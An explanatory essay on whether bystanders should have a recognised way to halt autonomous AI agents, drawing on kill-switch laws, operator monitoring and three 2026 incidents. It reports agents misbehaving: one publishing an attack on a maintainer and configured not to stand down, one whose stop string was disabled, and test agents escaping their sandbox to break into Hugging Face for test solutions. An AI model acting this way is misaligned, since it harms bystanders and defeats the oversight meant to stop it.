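# Should bystanders have a legitimate way to halt deployed autonomous agents?

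## What would it mean for a bystander to halt an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. It may be a program, a robot or a vehicle. A program that reads an inbox, decides which messages need an answer and sends the replies is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send is not. Operator, which the AI company OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early consumer agent that could order groceries or book a flight by typing and clicking in a web browser. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots, which produce material on request, and agents to autopilots, which carry out the task.

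Many agents now work among people who neither run them nor asked for them, on pavements and roads, in shared code repositories, and on wikis and other websites. The question is whether those people should have a recognised way to stop an agent. This question is ambiguous because "stop" covers several different acts, and a "right" to stop something can mean at least three things in law.

### The people around an agent

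A bystander is anyone who is affected by an agent, or present where it acts, but is not one of its principals. Principals are the people or organisations whose instructions the agent's designers intend it to follow. They include the operator, who runs the agent and answers for it, the user, for whom it is doing a task, and normally the developer. The term comes from the common law of agency, in which, as Kolt explains, one party agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program does not agree to anything as an estate agent does, but it is still subject to its principals' control. Bystanders have given the agent no task and have no say over it unless some rule gives them one.

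Designers already think carefully about how much say the user should have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels, each with a role for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (An "operator" here is a user who does most of the planning, not the company that runs the system.) The closer the user's role is to observer, the less likely it is that any principal is watching when something goes wrong, and the person best placed to notice may then be a bystander.

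The bystander meets the agent in a shared space, a physical or online place that the agent's principals do not exclusively control. Pavements and wikis that anyone may edit are shared spaces, but a warehouse that admits only the operator's staff is not.

Three cases show the difference between operators, users and bystanders. In the first, a delivery robot carrying a restaurant order along a narrow pavement keeps edging forward at a woman in a wheelchair who is trying to get past. The company that runs the robot is the operator, the customer waiting for the order is the user, and the woman is a bystander. In the second, a driverless taxi turns into a street where firefighters have laid out their hoses. The passenger is a user and the firefighters are bystanders, but the passenger also becomes a bystander after getting out and walking away. In the third, someone has told a software agent to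 improve a public online encyclopaedia written by volunteers, and it is adding articles with invented references faster than the volunteers can check them. The person who gave the instruction may be both operator and user, and may be anonymous. The volunteers, the readers and the organisation that hosts the site are all bystanders, though the host, unlike the readers, can block accounts.

### Five kinds of stopping

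People use "stop", "switch off" and "kill switch" loosely for at least five acts.

- A pause suspends the agent's work and keeps whatever it needs to resume. The delivery robot rolls to the edge of the pavement and waits. The software agent finishes the edit it has begun and makes no more.
- A stop in place ends all activity at once, wherever the agent happens to be. This is right when a child is in front of the wheels and badly wrong when the taxi is on a level crossing. Hence the engineering idea of a safe state, the condition a machine should enter on stopping so that the stop itself does no harm. Software needs one as well, since an abrupt stop can leave a change to a database half made.
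- Exclusion keeps the agent out of one place and leaves it free to act elsewhere. The encyclopaedia blocks the agent's account, and the agent carries on at another site.
- Shutdown switches off the whole agent, with every task it is doing for anyone. Where one system drives many vehicles, this can take an entire fleet off the road.
- Deletion erases the agent's model, its memory or both. Without a copy nobody can reverse it, and it may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

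These distinctions already appear in products and in draft law. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would separate shutdown from deletion by requiring a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

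The bystander question concerns the pause and the stop in place. Both are halts because the agent stops acting for the time being and nobody deletes or alters it. Shutdown and deletion have effects far beyond what a bystander can see. The woman on the pavement knows about one robot, but not what the rest of the fleet is doing or who depends on it. If she has misjudged the situation, a short halt delays somebody's dinner, whereas a deletion cannot be undone. The nearest alternative to a halt is exclusion. Blocking the agent's account may be all that the encyclopaedia's volunteers need, although it does not protect the next website.

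A power to halt an agent is a remedy for something the agent is doing. It does not help when the problem is that the agent is in the way, and it may make matters worse. If the taxi has stalled across the gate of a fire station, for example, it has already stopped, and the firefighters need somebody to move it.

Halting is also less straightforward for software than for physical machines. Anyone who immobilises the robot stops its work on the pavement. The encyclopaedia's volunteers can see a software agent's account name and edits, but the program runs on computers they cannot reach. Axios notes that even companies cannot stop a powerful AI system by switching off a single machine, because such systems run across many. Volunteers can therefore usually exclude a software agent, but to halt it they need the cooperation of its operator, its computing supplier, or the agent itself, if its makers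 have given it the disposition to accept being stopped, which researchers call corrigibility.

### Being able to stop a machine and having the right to

A stop power is a halt that the law or the rules of a place permit a person to make, so the ability to stop an agent is not enough by itself. Almost anyone can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, and a determined person can tip it over, but a passer-by who does so for fun has no permission. A person can also have permission without the ability. A volunteer whose site requires agents to stop on request is permitted to halt one, but may have no way to make it comply.

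Permission comes in several strengths. Lawyers take their vocabulary for these largely from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who observed in 1913 that judges were using the word "right" for several different relations between two people. Hohfeld paired each relation with the other person's position. Someone with a privilege does no wrong by acting, and the other person has no claim that they refrain. Someone with a claim can insist that the other person do something, and the other person has a duty to do it. Someone with a power can change the other person's legal position by their own act, as a landlord does by serving a valid notice to quit.

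If the woman has only a privilege, she may press a button on the robot or hold it back with her hand, and the company cannot sue her for that. But the company need not fit a button, and an employee at a remote desk may restart the robot a second later. If she has a claim, she can demand a means of stopping it that works, such as a button she can reach from a wheelchair or a telephone number that somebody answers. If she has a power, pressing the button obliges the company to leave the robot still until the stop is lifted. Somebody must then decide who may lift it, which could be the woman, an official, or the company after a fixed delay.

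A privilege alone counts as a stop power in the broad sense. It also burdens the operator least, taking away little more than a ground for complaint. A claim costs money, because someone has to design the control, maintain it and answer the telephone. A legal power goes further and temporarily subjects part of the operator's business to a stranger's decision. Someone could consistently support giving every pedestrian a privilege but oppose giving any of them a power, so anyone arguing for "the right to stop an agent" needs to specify which of these they support.

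### Who holds stop powers now

The main stop procedures that companies and legislators have written for AI systems leave the decision with operators or with governments.

Operators come first because they control the computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for pausing an agent's activity, introduced after agents running on the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot determine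 conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Under the 30-minute rule, doubt counts in favour of stopping, which is an unusual and rather demanding standard for a company to impose on its own research. The rule applies to training and evaluation runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools, and to all tool use by OpenAI's Astra models. Carrying out a decision to stop is much faster than reaching one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and that also halts output if the system itself goes down. The 30-minute process begins with an automated alert and ends with a decision by staff, and a complaint from outside cannot trigger it.

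An operator's control also depends on knowing that something is wrong. Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial and that the monitoring reliably caught only eight. Because the attacks were specially designed, the results are little help in predicting how quickly a delivery company would notice a robot bothering someone on a pavement. But they are evidence against assuming that operators will always know when to stop an agent.

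The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, will require a stop control for some systems that it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires the provider (roughly the developer) to supply the system to the deployer (in most cases the operator) with this control. Overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These overseers are people assigned to the job. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which presumably benefits bystanders too, but it does not give them the control.

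The duty does not apply yet, either. The European Union postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

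Even then, Article 14 fits the three cases poorly. A delivery robot is probably machinery, and the same regulation moves machinery into a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, are in the same part of the annex. Adding articles to an encyclopaedia is not among the uses listed in Annex III.

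In the United States, proposals for a stop control rely on government or on control over the supply of chips. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with valid authorisation, so that whoever issued the licences could switch them off. A more concrete proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. In a statement from Lieu's office, one supporter said the bill would fill a gap, because no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

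The bill before the U.S. Congress would cover companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such an incident could be a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, or a loss of control in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face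 breach began during such testing.

This would be a power in Hohfeld's strict sense. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Bystanders would have no role in this process. The company would have to notify only the system's operators and users of an order, as far as practicable, and the nonpublic information it gave the department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

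## What can a bystander do today when an agent causes trouble?

Bystanders can only use the controls on their own website or server, complain to someone else, or appeal to the public. Three incidents from 2026 show how effective these options are. In February an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, in March another agent edited Wikipedia without approval, and in July a group of agents broke into a company's computers. In each case it matters who could have stopped the agents, who did, and how long that took.

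### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

In February, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work through tasks on its own. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

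Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the series of posts from which Willison took that title. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also written up this task as a first exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

Shambaugh's refusal kept the code out of matplotlib, but his position allowed him to do nothing more. He had no control over the agent's blog, where the attack of about 1,100 words stayed up even after the agent published an apology. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

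The code proposal, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack took one or two of those hours. He said somebody might have steered the agent for part of the time, but clearly not for all of it. To stop the attack before publication, a bystander would have had an hour or two to notice it and find someone able to act.

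That someone was the operator, who came forward anonymously about six days later. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, and when it mentioned a comment from another programmer, usually told it to respond by itself. When the agent passed on the angry reaction to its attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional". So the operator knew something had gone wrong and could have stopped the agent, but left it running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh notes that the operator never explained why.

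The model providers and GitHub each had partial control over the agent. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider could presumably have cut off its own model, but the agent could have carried on with another. OpenClaw is also open source and works with models that people can run on their own computers, so a bystander may have no company to complain to. GitHub was better placed to intervene, because the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code, comments and blog. Suspending the account would probably have stopped most of the agent's public activity, but the account was still active in the days after the attack.

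Shambaugh could not easily have gone to court either. He did not think the post was libellous, and he told Weiss that identifying the operator would have required a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to the email provider, and perhaps more. He also said that a legal process that takes a couple of years is too slow for this kind of harm.

How far the agent acted alone is still uncertain. Shambaugh puts 75% on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human having pretended to be an agent. The speed of the research and writing suggests autonomy, but no outsider has seen the agent's full logs or can check the operator's account. These odds matter a good deal for deciding how much to blame the operator, but less for deciding who could have stopped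 the agent, since the operator could have done so in both of the likelier scenarios.

Asking the agent directly to stop might not have worked, because its personality file included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let humans or other AI systems intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the first instruction had been added. Shambaugh instead asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub's staff not to delete its account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. The account then went quiet, though he does not say whether his shutdown request was the reason.

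### TomWikiAssist and the text string

Wikipedia's editors had much more authority over the site where an agent was causing trouble. The most detailed report is *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopaedia. In the first week of March, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-made and raised the matter on 6 March. The agent soon confirmed that it ran on OpenClaw and on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It had not gone through Wikipedia's required approval process for bots, and the site already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch.

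An editor then tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. This was an external stop signal, which is placed in an agent's surroundings and can halt it without access to its model or servers. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked its account. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked what the agent had been for, in case it was still active. It answered at length on its talk page, the discussion page that a blocked account can normally still edit. An editor posted the string again, but this time the agent continued. According to The Wikipedian, an editor who searched the agent's public code history found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

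Other accounts leave out the first success. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March, TomWikiAssist acknowledges that an editor posted the string twice but says it had no effect on the agent's responses. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) likewise describes a kill switch that did not work. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) mentions an attempt to use one but not the result. The last two accounts both draw on 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, so they are not independent of each other.

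The accounts are compatible if the agent and the press were describing the string's effect after the operator had changed the code. Only The Wikipedian separates the two attempts, which is a reason to prefer its version. Still, the evidence that the first attempt succeeded is weaker than it looks. The agent stopped posting after the string appeared, but an editor also blocked its account, and it next wrote on its talk page only when somebody asked it a question. The block, or having nothing to answer, could explain part of the silence. The change to the code suggests that the string did have an effect, because an operator has little reason to protect an agent against a string that does nothing. The string probably worked once, but a single uncontrolled incident cannot establish how reliable such signals are.

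Even on the favourable reading, the halt lasted less than a week, and the operator could undo it without anyone's permission. The editor found a way to stop the agent but had no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to oblige its operator to keep it stopped.

After the second attempt, the agent wrote a complaint against the editor. It cited Wikipedia's rule against harassment and called the string "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate in a talk page discussion". It also objected to an insult and to questions about its operator's identity. Because it was blocked, it could not file the complaint in the proper place, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. An administrator then also removed its access to the talk page.

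There seems to be little reason for a rule protecting contributors to cover an account with no permission to contribute, but the agent's operator made much the same objection. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, and he stopped following its work closely after a few edits. ForkLog reports that he did not mind the editors wanting to block the agent, but thought they went too far by manipulating it and trying to identify him. According to Gizmodo, he also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so its blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted after being stopped.

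The formal block was more effective than the string. By 12 March, six days after the volunteers raised the alarm, the agent could no longer post anywhere on Wikipedia, and in a blog post it called the original block "fair". But it continued to write on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, neither of which Wikipedia's administrators controlled.

The editors were also lucky to learn who the operator was, because the agent volunteered a name, though it later declined to confirm the person's other online accounts. This was awkward because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a contributor's real identity, and the editors did not know whether the name was correct. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who blocked the account, said that the agent's openness had been lucky, since other agents have a reason to hide what they are. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind,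 which had ignored warnings and used what looked like ordinary household internet connections. They blocked that account too.

Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules the next day. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a guideline that bars language-model text from both new and existing articles, with narrow exceptions such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. Lebleu, who proposed it, argued that an agent can work around the clock and disrupt on a much larger scale than a human editor. The guideline gives editors a clearer reason to exclude an agent.

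### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was a bystander, although one with a professional security team. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet, and nobody there had told them to attack another company, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test problems, and broke in to look for them.

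OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents were inside the infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a thorough response within the company's systems. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion. Staff closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, and brought in outside specialists. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its part on 21 July, it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure before the two companies' teams made contact.

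When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had reported the break-in to the police but could not name a culprit. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, and it was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

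Safeguards meant to restrain attackers also held up the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. A smaller organisation without such computers might have been stuck. The agents themselves were running with many of their safeguards deliberately turned off for the test.

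Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source either, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks from 13 July and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. They were therefore still active three days after Hugging Face publicly described the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

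Unusual activity in its own systems finally alerted OpenAI on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found an OpenAI hostname. The connection became clear only when the companies compared their findings.

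OpenAI then stopped the tests. By 23 July it reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, although staff found one more copy on 29 July. Hugging Face had cleared the agents from its own systems about ten days before OpenAI finished most of its shutdown.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Its technical report records that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company told Axios that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would improve how OpenAI watches its agents, but Hugging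 Face would still have no way to stop them itself.

### Exclusion without a way to reach the operator

All three bystanders could keep the agents out of their own spaces once they had noticed them. Shambaugh refused the code, Wikipedia's administrators blocked the account, and Hugging Face removed the agents from its servers. None of them could stop an agent from acting elsewhere. That left Shambaugh unable to stop the agent when it responded to his refusal by attacking him on a blog he did not control.

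They also depended on the operator's side to learn who was responsible. Rathbun's operator came forward but stayed anonymous, TomWikiAssist supplied a name, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the hostname to OpenAI on its own, but it had not identified the source at the time of its disclosure. A way to link agents to their operators would help, although operators with something to hide would have good reason to avoid it.

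Somebody has to notice an agent before anyone can exclude it. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had attempted unapproved edits earlier in the year and had tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The findings came from the foundation's own investigation (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), and most website owners could not afford a similar one.

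These three incidents, all online, are not enough to establish how often bystanders are left without help, because an operator who answers an email and stops an agent the same afternoon is unlikely to make the news. But the people affected were unusually capable: an engineer who understood how agents work, experienced Wikipedia administrators, and a technology company with its own security staff. Someone without their skills would probably have managed less. In each case the operator could have stopped the agent, but the bystanders had no dependable way to get the operator to do so.

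## Do bystanders have a moral claim to stop an agent that affects them?

The lack of a dependable way to stop an agent is unfair to bystanders only if they ought to have one. Supporters of a stop power can appeal to risk, knowledge, freedom and the prevention of harm. Opponents can answer that this power would replace public judgement with private force, interrupt lawful business, favour the wrong people and make shared places less tolerant.

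Much of the relevant theory is about self-help, which means protecting one's own rights without first going to a court or an official. *Property Rights on the Frontier* (2005), a Journal of Law, Economics & Policy symposium on whether victims of computer attacks may defend themselves, contains several of the main positions. In its opening article, the legal scholar Richard Epstein separates ordinary precautions, such as locking a door, from acts that are normally wrongs and so need special justification, such as taking goods back by force. Blocking an agent's account on one's own website is a precaution, but a bystander who grabs a stranger's robot needs a moral justification, because that is normally a wrong.

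### Risks that bystanders never accepted

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his parents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the case to argue that exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them even if no harm follows.

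Bystanders could argue that exposing people to serious risk without their agreement wrongs them, that some agents do this, and that people may stop a wrong that someone is doing to them. Philosophers disagree about why exposing people to such risk wrongs them, and the disagreement affects what a bystander could demand. Aaron James, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, holds that people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to risk. A stop button would serve that interest directly. Rahul Kumar holds that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian by breaking a legitimate expectation that drivers will keep risk within acceptable limits. If Kumar is right, nobody has a reason to stop a robot that stays within those limits.

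Lack of consent alone would justify too many interventions. Every driver puts other people at some risk without asking them, so any pedestrian would be entitled to halt any car. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that road users cannot avoid imposing small risks on one another. The argument therefore needs a threshold for how serious a risk must be, and somebody other than the pedestrian probably has to set it. The last premise also needs more support than it usually gets, because people whom a company has wronged may deserve compensation or better regulation without being entitled to stop the machine themselves.

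### What the person on the scene can see

A bystander may notice a danger that a distant operator has missed. The woman in the wheelchair, for example, knows that the robot is edging towards her even if the company's sensors don't detect it. If waiting for the operator would let the harm happen, and stopping the machine is safe, it seems perverse to forbid the one person who knows about the danger from acting.

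*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. Anyone can recognise the hazard without expertise and press the button without permission. Stopping is generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. Agents often lack these features, because a passer-by may not know whether a driverless taxi can stop safely where it is, or who else depends on a software agent. A bystander's local knowledge therefore best supports a power to stop the machine when the danger is visible and the machine has a reliable safe state.

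People who see a danger don't always act on it. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. Such inaction may be unusual, since a study of security-camera footage that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But an operator would take a serious risk if it cut back its own monitoring because the public had a stop button.

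### Living at another's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object even when nothing has gone wrong. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines dominating another's choice as having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking about politics dominates that worker's choice even if the employer is easy-going and never would, so the worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission.

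On this argument, a company that can fill a pavement with robots without answering to the people who walk there has this kind of power over them, even if the robots behave perfectly. Giving pedestrians a way to stop a robot would return some of the control to them. Maheshwari and Nyholm make a similar argument about Chandler, Arizona. They say that companies had moved their tests to the state to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and that no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. The dominator here is the company rather than the car, because Pettit holds that a dominator must be aware of its power.

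Pettit is concerned chiefly with power over the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, and does not condemn every unwelcome power. These liberties plausibly include getting along a pavement. He thinks people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He adds that they may need no protection against trivial penalties, and that social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful without help from the law.

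Critics doubt that an unused power makes anyone unfree. *Freedom and Domination* (Aristotelian Society, 2024) reports an objection from defenders of freedom as non-interference, who hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on its mere possibility. If they are right, a robot that almost never gets in anyone's way barely reduces anyone's freedom. Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, in which one human being ranks below another. Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to say that a person ranks below a collective body, so on his view a pedestrian's complaint against a delivery company would have to take some other form.

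A more damaging objection is that, by the theory's own standard, a power to stop any robot at will is itself a power to interfere at will. It would leave the robot's user, who may be a housebound person waiting for groceries, dependent on the goodwill of every stranger along the route. Pettit holds that basic liberties must be ones everyone can enjoy at the same time, and an unconditional stop power would fail that test. Non-domination therefore supports a check on operators, provided that whoever uses the check is also constrained. It does not require bystanders to hold that check, since inspectors or courts would be sufficient if they were effective and quick enough.

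### Preventing harm to others

Almost everyone accepts that a person may act to prevent serious harm to someone else, and accepting this doesn't require settling on a theory of risk or freedom first. If a robot is about to push a child into the road, an onlooker may hold the robot back, provided that doing so is likely to help and does much less harm than it prevents.

Self-help theory extends this permission to strangers. Epstein argues that people may do for others whatever those others may do to protect themselves, under the same standards. Douglas Lichtman, another contributor to the symposium, explains that the law tolerates such acts because officials cannot arrive in time to prevent certain imminent harms. He adds that self-defence is allowed only when the harm is imminent, the response is proportionate, and the defender has first tried any reasonably safe way of avoiding the harm.

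These limits make the argument hard to reject, but they also restrict it to emergencies. Most trouble that agents cause, such as poor edits or a cluttered pavement, is neither imminent nor grave. Helpers can also go too far, and Epstein warns that a posse in one case can easily become a band of marauders in the next.

Permission to rescue is also of little use if there is no way to stop the machine. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept. Where someone could in principle have stopped the system, what was missing for physical harms and for agents was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority. The percentages are rough because they depend on how the models classified the incident reports. Still, they suggest that many rescuers would need a working control as well as permission.

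### Is a private stop a form of vigilantism?

Some arguments favor leaving the decision to halt an agent to officials. John Locke thought that people judge their own cases badly, and that this is a main reason to have governments. A pedestrian annoyed by a robot is likewise not an impartial judge of whether it did anything wrong. Epstein, who discusses Locke's argument, adds that private force may be unjustified, which makes the original dispute worse, and that even justified force may provoke violence or injure someone uninvolved.

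Eugene Volokh, in *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, objects to calling this kind of defence vigilantism. Vigilantes punish suspected offenders, which American law forbids, but the law has always let people use some force to stop an attack on themselves or their property. Volokh adds that the police are often slower than the victim, lack the time to investigate every crime, and may not take some people's requests for help seriously.

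The distinction works well for agents. Holding back a robot until it is safe to pass is defence, whereas slashing the tyres of a parked car because its owner runs unpopular trials is closer to punishment. But Volokh acknowledges that his reply does not deal with mistakes. A victim of a computer attack might disable the wrong machine, or a hijacked one that belongs to a hospital. Orin Kerr, answering him on the same blog, argues that attackers can easily disguise where an attack comes from, and that a right to strike back would encourage people to trick one victim into attacking another. It is much harder to be sure which machine to stop when the agent is software than when it is a robot in plain view.

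Locke's worry is also a weaker objection to a halt than to most private force. After someone halts a robot for two minutes, an official or the company can still decide who was right. But if nobody does, the bystander's first impression becomes the final decision by default.

### Lawful business and other people's property

Operators can say that they have broken no rule. Henry Smith, a property scholar, describes the law as starting from a general liberty to act unless something forbids it. If a city has allowed delivery robots on its pavements, a passer-by who stops one seems to take away what the city has granted, and to harm the customer as well as the company.

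Smith's analysis of pollution suggests how far this objection applies. If the law permits a factory to emit smoke, the factory has only a privilege to emit it, so its neighbours have no duty to let the smoke through and may block it with a wall. By the same reasoning, a company's permission to use the pavement does not oblige pedestrians to clear a path, so a woman who merely stays where she is takes nothing the company was entitled to.

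Touching the robot needs separate justification, because the company owns it and an owner can normally forbid others to touch their property. Smith argues that defining exceptions to this right is burdensome, so the law tends to make them only when a lot is at stake. It usually grants a narrow privilege to act. A right to self-help, which would also oblige the other party not to interfere, requires even higher stakes and greater urgency. A bystander would therefore need a fairly good reason to press the robot's stop button, and a much better one to oblige the company to leave it stopped.

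### Who would use the power?

Self-help tends to favour people who already have advantages. Neal Katyal imagines police announcing that they will no longer investigate car theft. Thefts might fall, because fewer people would own cars and the rest would buy alarms, but people who could not afford protection would lose the use of a car. A stop power could have a similar bias towards people who are confident and quick enough to step up to a moving machine. People who are frail or cannot reach the button may be unable to use it. Hostile people could also use the power as easily as frightened ones.

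Lichtman favours self-help when it lets each listener decide what to hear, but distrusts heckling because it lets some of the audience decide for everyone. Someone who halts every robot he meets because he dislikes robots is, like a heckler, deciding for everyone.

But withholding a stop power would not prevent bolder people from acting. In Chandler, residents had no stop button, and some threw rocks anyway. An accessible control would let people who would never grab a machine stop one too. Katyal prefers what he calls community self-help, in which groups work with the government and focus on prevention. A residents' association with a direct line to the operator would fit his model, but it would be too slow for someone with a robot right in front of her.

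### The value of putting up with things

Pavements and wikis work partly because people tolerate minor annoyances. They step around prams, dogs and café tables, and they leave alone edits they would have worded differently. Informal understandings often handle such friction more easily than law does. Smith gives the example of neighbours, who normally rely on custom to decide when someone may come in to fetch a stray pet or toy. If every irritation justified halting an agent, people would have less reason to be this tolerant.

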